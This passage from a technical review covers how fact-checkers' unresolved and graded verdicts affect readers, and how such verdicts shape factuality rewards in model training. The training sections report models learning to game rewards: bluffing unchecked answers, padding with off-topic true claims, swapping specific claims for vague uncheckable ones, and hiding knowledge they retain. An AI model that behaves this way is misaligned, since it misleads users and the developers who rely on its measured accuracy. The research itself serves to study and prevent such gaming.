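A single score can also rank systems correctly when its exact value is wrong. In the FActScore study, human annotators gave InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI scores of 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. Automated scoring gave 47.6%, 65.1% and 72.3%, which are all too high but in the same order. Automation made it practical to compare 12 models and human writers on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost about $26,000 to check by hand.

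A comparison between models has to use the same checker throughout. On FactBench's hardest prompts, four checkers gave GPT-4o scores between 57% and 87%, partly because they split answers differently. A fair ranking would choose the checker and the weight for unresolved claims in advance, and publish the verdict counts alongside the score. It should report how often each model declined to answer, since FActScore leaves those cases out. It should also give the number of claims each model made, because GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37.

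## Showing unresolved and graded verdicts to readers

Developers can compare systems by counting verdicts, but a reader usually sees a single label beside a sentence and has to guess what it means. Two experiments on how readers respond to inconclusive labels seem to conflict. In one, the label made people believe a claim less, but in the other, an inconclusive check made people believe false headlines more.

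### Two experiments with opposite results

In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2021) surveyed 11,145 young American adults about ten rumours that Snopes had rated unproven. Each participant rated a rumour from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), saw either an invented fact-checking result or none, and rated the rumour again.

Three of the five possible results were inconclusive. "Mixed evidence" meant that fact-checkers' verdicts covered the whole range from true to false, "divided evidence" meant that they split between the two ends, and "lack of evidence" meant that fact-checkers had too little information to judge. People who saw "lack of evidence" gave final ratings 0.21 points lower than people who saw no result, and close to those of people who saw "mostly false". This drop is only about a twentieth of the scale's length,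 but it is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large. The mixed and divided results made no clear difference to ratings.

Park and colleagues think that people avoid claims whose odds they can't estimate. The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. Readers may assume that a true rumour would have left some evidence, and so count the lack of evidence against the rumour, which is sometimes correct under Bayes' rule.

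*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the other experiment, which used real headlines and a real chatbot. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 headlines about US politics, half of them false. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Among those asked about belief, 247 saw a check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline and 241 saw no checks. The checks were inconclusive for two of the false headlines, and belief in these was 9 percentage points higher among the people who saw the checks. In the sharing group, willingness to share them was about 10 points higher with the checks.

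ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current checker with web search would give inconclusive verdicts on different headlines. The experiment is still useful evidence of how people react to an inconclusive verdict.

Making the checker rule on everything would not necessarily have been better. When ChatGPT wrongly called four true headlines false, belief in them fell by almost 13 points, a larger effect than its uncertainty had. Prompts that forced it to answer "true" or "false" did not make it more accurate overall.

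### Differences that could explain the conflict

Participants in the ChatGPT experiment never saw the label "unsure". The researchers applied it afterwards, when they sorted ChatGPT's written answers. Many of those answers said that the event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened. "Possible" is mildly encouraging, while "lack of evidence" is mildly discouraging. These answers also described ChatGPT's lack of information, whereas "lack of evidence" describes what fact-checkers could not find.

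The participants' starting beliefs differed too. Park and colleagues called their survey "True or False? Rate an Unproven Claim", so everyone had a reason for doubt before seeing any result, and 53% initially rated the rumour false. DeVerna and colleagues presented their headlines as ordinary social media posts, with a picture and a source.

The two studies also differed in how many verdicts participants saw. Those in the ChatGPT experiment each saw 40 checks, 22 of which had a verdict of false. A headline that ChatGPT couldn't confirm may have seemed fairly credible next to those. Participants in the rumour survey saw only one result, so they had no such contrast.

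The main weakness of the evidence is how few items were tested. Hundreds of people reacted to ChatGPT's uncertainty about false headlines, but there were only two such headlines, so an odd phrase in one of the two checks could have produced much of the effect. The analysis was also exploratory, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 16.4 points. Park and colleagues used ten rumours and still call their findings suggestive.

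With so many differences, the two results can both be right. Neither gives a general answer to how readers interpret an unresolved verdict.

### What "unsure" was worth as evidence

Readers who believed a headline more after an inconclusive check may have been rational, since ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and only two of the 20 false ones.

| ChatGPT's check | True headlines | False headlines | Share that were true |
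|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| False | 4 | 18 | 18% |

Bayes' rule gives the same figure for the middle row:

odds after "unsure" = odds before × (13/20) / (2/20) = odds before × 6.5

If a headline had even odds of being true, an "unsure" from ChatGPT raised them to 6.5 to 1, a probability of 87%. Someone who knew ChatGPT's record should therefore have been considerably more confident in a headline after an "unsure", which would have misled them about the two false headlines but not the 13 true ones.

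DeVerna and colleagues describe telling participants that ChatGPT wrote the checks, but they don't mention telling them how often it was unsure about true and false headlines, so participants couldn't do this calculation directly. Some might have noticed that ChatGPT called many headlines false and guessed that "unsure" meant a headline was more likely to be true. But then belief should also have risen for the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise there. The calculation shows what an informed reader should have concluded, but it probably doesn't explain why the participants changed their minds.

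The 87% is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If ChatGPT had been unsure about three false headlines instead of two, the figure would be 81%, and with only one it would be 93%. The figure also depends on what share of the claims are true to begin with. Among claims that people send to a fact-checker because they look suspicious, perhaps only one in five is true, and an "unsure" verdict would then raise the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 62%.

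A different checker could give "unresolved" the opposite meaning. Suppose a verifier with a good search tool leaves 10% of true claims unresolved and 40% of false ones, because it finds no sources for invented details. False claims are then four times as likely as true ones to be marked "unresolved", so the label lowers a claim's probability of being true from 50% to 20%. The label's meaning therefore depends on how often the checker applies it to true and to false claims, which readers can't learn from the word alone.

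The meaning of "unsure" can also change after an update. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so ChatGPT may have been unsure about them because they were too new. Adding web search would remove much of that problem, but "unsure" would then appear on different headlines, and readers who had learned to take it as mild encouragement would be wrong.

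A developer can estimate how often unresolved claims are true by thoroughly investigating a sample of them. It makes sense to do this separately for each reason a claim is unresolved, because claims with no source, like the train story in the Ellenby Bridge answer, and claims with two conflicting sources, like the death toll, are unlikely to prove true equally often.

### Warnings in the wrong place

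A puzzle experiment shows how much depends on which items get a warning. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI system chooses one. The AI's choice was often wrong. Participants had to decide whether to accept it, and most of them couldn't see the board. These are the results for the groups that relied on the AI's messages:

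| What the AI's messages contained | Correct choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The original message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with a warning on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with a warning whenever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

The original messages gave participants no way to tell right choices from wrong ones. The description let them compare the chosen piece with the one requested, and they accepted fewer wrong choices without rejecting more correct ones. Warnings helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, placed them only on errors.

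A deployed system has no labels showing which of its choices are wrong. When warnings were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, participants accepted slightly fewer wrong choices than with the description alone but rejected many more correct ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong choices shrank from 22 percentage points to 10. On the turns used in this study, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying its errors, so the warnings were close to random.

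The description in the puzzle task plays much the same role as the evidence for a verdict, and the warning much the same role as an "unresolved" label, although choosing puzzle pieces is very different from checking facts. If the comparison holds, a verifier that withholds verdicts at the wrong times could leave readers worse off than one that shows the evidence without a label, but nobody has tested this with unresolved claims.

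### Claims without a label

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled items. In December 2016, Facebook began marking some false stories as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers could reach only a fraction of the stories, so one without a warning might be unchecked or might have been checked and found true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether people assume that stories without a warning have been verified.

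Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a "disputed" warning on six of the 12 false headlines. The warnings somewhat reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But the group that saw warnings rated the headlines without one as somewhat more accurate than the first group did, whether those headlines were true or false. The researchers call this the implied truth effect.

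It can be reasonable for readers to trust a headline more because it has no warning. Suppose a reader gives a headline even odds of being true and thinks that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines and never make mistakes. Every true headline would then appear without a warning, and so would 60% of false ones. The probability that a headline without a warning is true is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 63%. This probability rises if the reader thinks fact-checkers examine a larger share of headlines.

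Also labelling true headlines removes the effect in this example, because 60% of true headlines and 60% of false ones would then have no label, and the probability that an unlabelled headline is true would stay at 50%. Pennycook and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When only false headlines had labels, people were more willing to share the unlabelled ones. When some true headlines carried a "TRUE" label, this effect disappeared and reversed slightly. Many participants in the warnings-only group said they thought unlabelled headlines had been verified, and far fewer said so when both labels were present.

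The remedy works in theory only if the checker settles true and false items about equally often. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly settled 18 of the 20 false headlines in the earlier experiment but only three of the 20 true ones. A display that labelled its "true" and "false" rulings and left the rest blank would still have given blank headlines the 6.5 to 1 advantage. A checker like this needs a visible label for unresolved items, preferably one that indicates whether they usually turn out to be true or false.

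*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, by Clayton, Blair and colleagues, reports another experiment, a May 2017 survey of 2,994 people with nine headlines, three of them true. It found no implied truth effect, as tags on false headlines did not measurably change belief in untagged ones. This only weakly contradicts the other result, because the effect found there was small and this experiment rules out only large effects on untagged headlines.

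In their survey, participants who first read a general warning about misleading articles believed false headlines less, but they also believed true headlines less. Many chatbots display a notice that the AI can make mistakes, which might have a similar effect, though the survey didn't test such notices.

Marking only the errors in an AI answer could mislead readers. If the Ellenby answer appears with a red mark only on the longest-bridge claim, a reader may assume that the other nine claims passed, when only six did. The train story and the death toll would look as reliable as the opening date. Both experiments used separate headlines, so the effect within a single answer is untested. It could be stronger there, because a reader can reasonably expect a checker to have checked the whole answer.

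### "Disputed", "false" and "I'm not sure"

Clayton and colleagues also compared two tags for false headlines, showing some participants Facebook's "Disputed" and others "Rated False by Snopes and Politifact". Both tags reduced belief in the headlines, but "Rated False" reduced it more. Neither measurably changed people's stated willingness to share them. The researchers had expected "Rated False" to work better because "Disputed" may suggest that the platform isn't sure whether it agrees with the fact-checkers.

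The effect of "disputed" is consistent with the rumour survey, in which "divided evidence" left belief unchanged, because the two terms describe different situations. When fact-checkers dispute a story, they reject it, while divided evidence means that they disagree with each other. "Disputed" is therefore a poor label for the Ellenby death toll, where two records conflict and neither has been shown to be wrong. Scottish jurors had similar trouble with "not proven", which some took to mean that the evidence favoured neither side.

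In a 2018 experiment, Michelle Amazeen and others compared corrections with and without a visual truth scale. The scale made corrections more effective in some conditions and did not provoke more resistance from partisans. This gives some support to showing readers a clear visual verdict, but the corrections concerned false claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about a scale's middle steps.

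Chatbots can express doubt in the wording of a sentence instead of beside it. Sunnie Kim and others tested this in 2024 with answers that began "I'm not sure, but". Later papers summarize the result differently. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, write that the phrase reduced reliance when the model was wrong, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" worked less well. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging lowered acceptance without making people more accurate. In both summaries, people relied less on hedged answers. The summaries differ on the more important question of whether people became better at telling which answers to reject.

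### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Experiments on how people use AI measure trust (how willing people say they are to depend on a system), reliance (whether they act on its output), and accuracy (whether their final decisions are right). These are easy to confuse, but a display can raise one without changing the others, so a finding that a label "increases trust" is not in itself a reason to use it.

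In an experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw shading on individual words. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

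People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI on 73% of questions, compared with 67% in the group without uncertainty information. Their agreement rose for both right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%), so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but people who saw them ran fewer web searches and felt less confident in their own final answers. Their odds of clicking a link were also less than half those of the group with no scores. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

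Participants who saw step scores may have treated them as a substitute for checking. One said the AI tool had already summarized the key information. Relying on the scores this way is risky because a language model's scores are often too high, even for wrong answers. The study doesn't establish that the level of detail caused the differences, because each level also had its own design and its own method of estimating uncertainty. Word shading, for example, was based on the probability the model assigned to each word, which differs from the probability that the statement is true.

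A much larger experiment measured only people's opinions of a chatbot. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a single exchange about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the screenshot contained a confidence label, a confidence percentage, source icons, a combination of these, or none. Among people who saw a statement of confidence, those randomly assigned a "high" one rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those assigned a "low" one rated it at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct had an equally small effect on the ratings.

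Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. This offers designers little reassurance, because in ordinary use nobody reveals the right answer and people may act on their first impression. Because the labels were random, the experiment also can't show whether accurate ones would help. Trust fell further after answers shown with high confidence than after those shown with low confidence, though part of that difference may arise because trust had started higher.

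Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that a confidence figure meant different things to different people. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, a reading that gives people little reason to check the answer themselves. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

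### What people do with the evidence

Readers can judge the evidence for themselves when it appears beside the verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two passages of evidence that participants could click to open on the same page. Some participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, then reported what they had based the decision on.

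| Information | Share of decisions in which people said they used it |
|---|---|
| Evidence passages | 67.8% |
| AI's explanation | 51.8% |
| AI's verdict | 41.1% |
| AI's certainty score | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

These are self-reports, but they are consistent with the click data, which show that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. In earlier experiments that offered links to outside pages, people followed the links far less often, 22–28% of the time in one and about 7% in another. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. Participants who had no written explanation opened more of the evidence, which suggests that a good explanation can save effort but can also replace checking.

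People followed the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. A higher certainty score led more people to follow the verdict (63% compared with 47%), but people said they relied on the score in only 31% of decisions, so they may underestimate how much such scores influence them.

The study did not test whether showing evidence made people more accurate, because every group had the evidence. Even with it, people accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Participants were also told to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable and could not see where it came from, which several of them disliked.

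The relation between trust and reliance is unclear in this experiment. Across all participants, those who said they trusted the AI more also followed it more (a correlation of 0.43), but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three explanation groups. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, these results are unlikely to both be right, and one may be a reporting error.

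One of the displays shows how a certainty score can confuse readers. The AI gave a verdict of "False" with 31% certainty to the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it takes to build. If 31% were the probability that the verdict is right, "true" would be the better verdict. The score came from a different calculation, but a reader has no way to know that. A verdict of "unresolved" would have avoided the confusion, but the system didn't have that option.

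People also find it harder to give an "unresolved" verdict. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people use an automatic checker, a chatbot, a data table and a chart builder to check an article about films. Participants could rule a claim verified, misleading or unverifiable. Their average confidence was 6.6 out of 7 in "verified" verdicts and 4.8 in "unverifiable" ones. The difference may be sensible, because one chart can settle a claim, but someone who hasn't found such a chart can't be sure that no other data would settle it.

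The researchers had planted one unverifiable claim in the article. Three of the five participants who judged it called it unverifiable, but the automatic checker never did. One claim is very thin evidence, but it illustrates a problem that no label design can fix, since readers can't respond to an "unresolved" verdict that the checker fails to give. The participants protected themselves by checking its work. In 55 cases someone built a chart after seeing the automatic verdict, and many trusted the AI tools less when two of them gave different numbers. Most participants worked with data and used AI daily, so ordinary readers might check less.

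### Wording and layout

The experiments support some wording choices but don't settle others. This table gives a suggested message for each kind of result, with the Ellenby answer as the example.

| Result | Suggested wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | "False: a survey lists a longer bridge downstream." | "Rated false" reduced belief in false headlines more than "disputed" did |
| No source found | "We searched newspapers and the county archive and found no source for this." | Untested. "Lack of evidence" on its own read much like "mostly false" |
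| Sources conflict | "Sources disagree: the builder recorded four deaths, a newspaper eleven." | "Divided evidence" did not lower belief. Giving both figures is untested |
| Too vague | "Too vague to check: the answer doesn't explain what the bridge did for the area." | Untested |
| Search failed | "Not checked: the search didn't work." | Untested, but many people took unlabelled headlines for verified ones |

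Every claim should have a visible status, including the supported ones, because "TRUE" labels removed the implied truth effect in one experiment. Clayton and colleagues found no such effect, but labelling supported claims has little downside. In a long answer, a faint mark on supported claims and a stronger one on the rest might avoid clutter. Nobody has tested whether readers notice the faint mark.

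The passage that decided the verdict should be on the same page as the claim, at most one click away. People opened such passages far more often than they followed links in earlier studies, and said they used them more than any other information. No one has tested whether this makes them more accurate. The eight AI users Warren and colleagues interviewed about confidence figures tended to prefer short excerpts in a drop-down panel to pop-ups and bare links. When sources conflict, showing an excerpt from each side seems the obvious extension, but this is also untested.

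A percentage needs a statement of what it measures, because people read it in at least four ways. A track record, such as "In our tests, 30 of 100 claims with this label proved true," may be easier to understand. It would also correct readers who think "unresolved" claims are usually true when they are usually false, or the reverse. No experiment described here tested this format, and the figures would need updating whenever the checker changes.

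In one study of medical questions, word-by-word shading raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones, so it is best avoided for now. People in the same study who saw scores for each reasoning step checked less, so those scores should also be used with caution.

A developer testing a display should use many unresolved claims (the ChatGPT experiment had only two), including some that later proved true and some that proved false. Asking readers how likely each claim is to be true would show whether their estimates match how often claims with that label prove true. Recording whether readers look further, and whether they end up right, would show whether the label helps them.

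## Turning claim verdicts into a training reward

A reader who sees "unresolved" beside a claim can look further or leave the question open. But training requires a numerical reward for every answer, so the developer has to decide in advance how an unresolved claim affects that reward. Training will then shift the model's writing toward whatever that decision rewards.

### How a reward changes the model

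In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the program scores them all. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score. The update makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores.)

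Suppose four answers about Ellenby Bridge score 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. Because the update applies to whole answers, a false sentence in the best answer also becomes more likely.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to natural selection, because kinds of answer that score above average become more common. The paper also points out that GRPO can't reinforce something the model never writes. If all the answers include the train story, training can't favour one that leaves it out. If all the answers to a question get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

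Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which limits how far it can go in pursuit of reward.

### Four ways to treat an unresolved claim

Suppose an answer's reward is the average score of its claims, where a supported claim scores 1 and a refuted one scores 0. The four treatments then differ only in the score they give an unresolved claim. The table shows the reward for the Ellenby answer and two edited versions. One leaves out the train story. The other replaces the false claim that the bridge is the longest on the River Sarn with "one of the great bridges of the Sarn", which is too vague to check.

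| Treatment | An unresolved claim earns | As written | Without the train story | With the false claim made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise it like a false claim | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ignore it | The average of the other claims | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Give partial credit | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Penalise only refuted claims | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Penalising unresolved claims removes any benefit of being vague, but it also rewards the model for dropping the train story, even if the story is true. This could remove a lot from answers about local history and recent events, though it would remove little from answers about well-documented subjects.

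In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The annotators counted claims that the evidence doesn't settle as unsupported, so more than 35% of these rejected claims may be true. Verdicts also depend on the source of evidence, since Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the biographical claims that a web search supported. These figures show that a reward based on such verdicts would penalise true claims, but not how many true claims a model would stop making.

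The effect on detail is clearer. Chen and colleagues found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding only the share of supported claims led to much shorter answers, because an answer with one supported claim gets the same reward as an answer with fifty. They added a term for the number of supported claims and another for the quality of the answer compared with the original model's. The second term is meant to keep the model from adding irrelevant facts to raise the count. In an early experiment, their model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

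Another option is to subtract a fixed penalty for every claim, correct or not. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, give 1 for each correct claim and set the penalty at 0.6. If unresolved claims count as incorrect, the Ellenby answer scores 6 − (10 × 0.6) = 0. Including a claim raises the expected reward only if the verifier is more than 60% likely to judge it correct. Raising the penalty to 1 made the model too cautious, probably because even a correct claim then adds nothing to the reward.

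Liu and Wang also use unresolved claims to teach the model to express doubt. Before training on the reward, they train the model to attach a confidence to each claim, with a target of about 0.5 when the evidence is inconclusive. The train story could then stay in the answer with a warning. Their full method raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the inconclusive claims.

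Ignoring unresolved claims protects the train story, but a model could then hide errors by making claims too vague to check. Making the longest-bridge claim vague raises the reward from 0.86 to 1, as much as deleting it would. Liu and Wang guard against this with a separate test, in which an answer scores −1 if it fails a minimum standard for checkable, relevant claims, however accurate it is otherwise. None of the experiments here trained a model to write long answers while ignoring unresolved claims, so it is still only a prediction that models would learn to hide errors this way.

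Partial credit can vary from claim to claim. One version of the reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an answer with a checklist of verified facts. For each claim the checklist doesn't cover, a second model estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the claim is to fall within what the original model reliably knows. This could give the train story and the vague sentence different scores. But the scores would be based on a model's estimates, not on evidence about the bridge, and training could exploit mistakes in those estimates.

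Penalising only refuted claims gives vague and untraceable claims full credit. Adding another vague sentence to the Ellenby answer raises its reward from 0.90 to 0.91, because the one refuted claim becomes a smaller share of the total. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested a reward of this type, equal to the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The model learned to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements rather than vague claims, and the answers got worse on a test of general quality.

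### When an uncheckable answer pays better

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured what happens when training rewards something the checker can't verify. In one task, a model must classify a Python function as correct or buggy. If it reports a bug, it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can test. But tests can't prove that a function is correct, so training rewards the answer "correct" without checking it.

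Let b be the reward for an unchecked "correct" and r the reward for a confirmed bug. Let p be the share of the model's bug reports that pass the test. On a buggy function, bluffing earns b every time, while an honest attempt earns p × r on average. The model should therefore stay honest when p × r is greater than b. One of the models started with a p of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

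Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven set-ups with small models, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. No run with p × r above b ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything, but most runs with p × r below b did. A few runs just below the threshold avoided this because the model got better at the honest task before bluffing became dominant.

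Rewarding honest answers much more heavily, with p × r at three times b, made both code models call about half of the correct functions buggy.

A model can also replace a specific claim with a vague one that the verifier leaves unresolved. Suppose a specific claim scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the verifier always gets this right. If an unresolved claim scores 0.5, the specific version has a higher expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the reward ignores unresolved claims, that threshold rises to 86% for the Ellenby answer, because a vague claim effectively scores the average of the other claims. If only refuted claims lose reward, a specific claim can never score higher than a vague one. This analysis extends a result about single verdicts to long answers, where nobody has tested it in this form.

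Training can hide knowledge without removing it. In some of the logic-puzzle runs that collapsed into bluffing, a simple statistical test could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity. A model that has learned to be vague might likewise retain the details it leaves out.

Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the order of training matters. They first gave a large reward for confirmed answers, then reduced it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept three runs at least 67% honest. Runs that had the smaller reward from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps. By analogy, a developer who wants to give partial credit could start with none and introduce it once most of the model's checkable claims are right.

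### Binary RAR, an all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. A language model compares the whole answer with up to eight passages in one step, without splitting it into claims. This is two to four times as fast as using VeriScore. The passages come from web pages collected before training, and the training set excludes any question for which fewer than three pages were found.

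They trained two versions of Qwen3, an open model, with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same models with a VeriScore reward that credits only supported claims. They also report win rates on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the general quality of answers.

| Model and reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
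| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

The percentages for long answers are averages over two tests, while a larger drop that the paper also quotes, from 76.2% to 45.8%, is for biographies alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, both rewards made long answers much more accurate, with Binary RAR only slightly ahead. The rewards differed more in their effect on quality, as AlpacaEval scores fell by 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward. The model trained on VeriScore tended to write broad statements that were easy to support.

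Binary RAR treats unresolved claims much like the reward that penalises only refuted ones, but diluting a false claim with true ones no longer helps. An answer with one false claim and nine true ones still gets 0. Making the longest-bridge claim in the Ellenby answer vague wouldn't help either, because the builder's records still contradict the death toll.

Training cut the average number of claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The model dropped many unsupported claims even though the reward doesn't penalise claims merely for lacking support. This is probably because any doubtful detail might contradict a document, and the model can't tell in advance which ones will. That risk wouldn't discourage claims too vague to contradict anything, and the study didn't count those. The study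 also can't show how many of the dropped claims were true, because its test counted unsupported claims as errors.

All-or-nothing scoring rewards brevity, because each extra claim adds another chance of a contradiction. When the developers set too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model wrote short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

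The penalty matters even more for short questions, because "I don't know" also earns 1. A model that always said so would get the maximum reward. With the penalty in place, the 8-billion-parameter model said it didn't know on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% of the time on GPQA, up from 49.4%. It gave slightly fewer right answers overall. But when the prompt required a best guess, it did as well as before on both sets, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. (Whether "I don't know" should earn as much as a right answer is a question for abstention rewards in general.)

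A later comparison was less favourable. *Only Say What You Know* trained models with binary RAR and with the VeriScore reward, then scored them on five sets of long answers using a measure that combines the share and number of supported claims. Binary RAR barely changed the average score for Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.8) and lowered it for Qwen3-4B (60.6 to 59.7), but raised it for Llama-3.1-8B (61.5 to 68.1). The VeriScore reward gave similar results. This isn't a direct replication, because the training questions and measure differed from the original ones. Still, if Qwen3 had again kept its correct claims and dropped most of the others, its score should have risen clearly.

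### Five methods that didn't reproduce in full

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five other methods for making models more factual, first in their original set-ups and then on one shared model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They could not fully reproduce any method's published results. They compared the methods on the shared model using two tests of long answers and two of short ones, and none did significantly better overall than the same model without factuality training.

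One of the five, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, is the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. That paper reported that the reward cut the rate of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and produced 23% more supported claims, with no loss of helpfulness. The reproduction found a small improvement on biographies after removing irrelevant claims, but no general gain. It ran for only a tenth of the original training steps, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from longer training.

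The reward included a relevance term to discourage off-topic claims, but the term contributed little, and 36% of the biographies contained claims that were true but off-topic. The reward also rises with the number of claims when the share of supported claims is fixed, so it favours longer answers.

Another method, FAITH, did the opposite. Its training data contained short reference answers, and the model learned to reply to open-ended questions with a word or a sentence. Its biographies had the highest share of supported claims in the comparison but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, so choosing a model by that share alone would have meant choosing the least informative one.

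Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. The rewards often disagreed with each other and with the tests. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest only because the others failed its format check. The reward in a third method, FLAME, scored the untrained model's answers above those of the model it had trained. The rewards therefore favoured length, format or brevity more than accuracy.

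The study gives reason to doubt gains that only the original developers have measured, particularly when the test resembles the reward. But it trained each method once, on one fairly small model, and updated only a small set of added parameters. It didn't test Binary RAR, and it doesn't show that factuality rewards can't work.

### How verifier errors weaken the signal

A verifier's mistakes change what training rewards. Take the simplest case, in which an answer is either right or wrong and the reward is 1 or 0. A right answer earns 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is the false-positive rate. GRPO compares answers with each other, so what matters is the difference:

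J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. Rad and colleagues show that if the error rates stay fixed, training improves the model when J is positive, makes no progress when J is 0, and makes the model worse when J is negative. As long as J is positive, verifier errors should slow learning but not change the final result. In their experiments with Python tasks, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at a J of 0, as predicted.

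*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. It reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones (J of about 0.90), while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J of about 0.50). Both checkers should support learning, but the language model gives a much weaker signal.

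The treatment of unresolved claims changes J as well. If a verdict of "unresolved" earns v, then:

J = (share of true claims supported − share of false claims supported) + v × (share of true claims unresolved − share of false claims unresolved)

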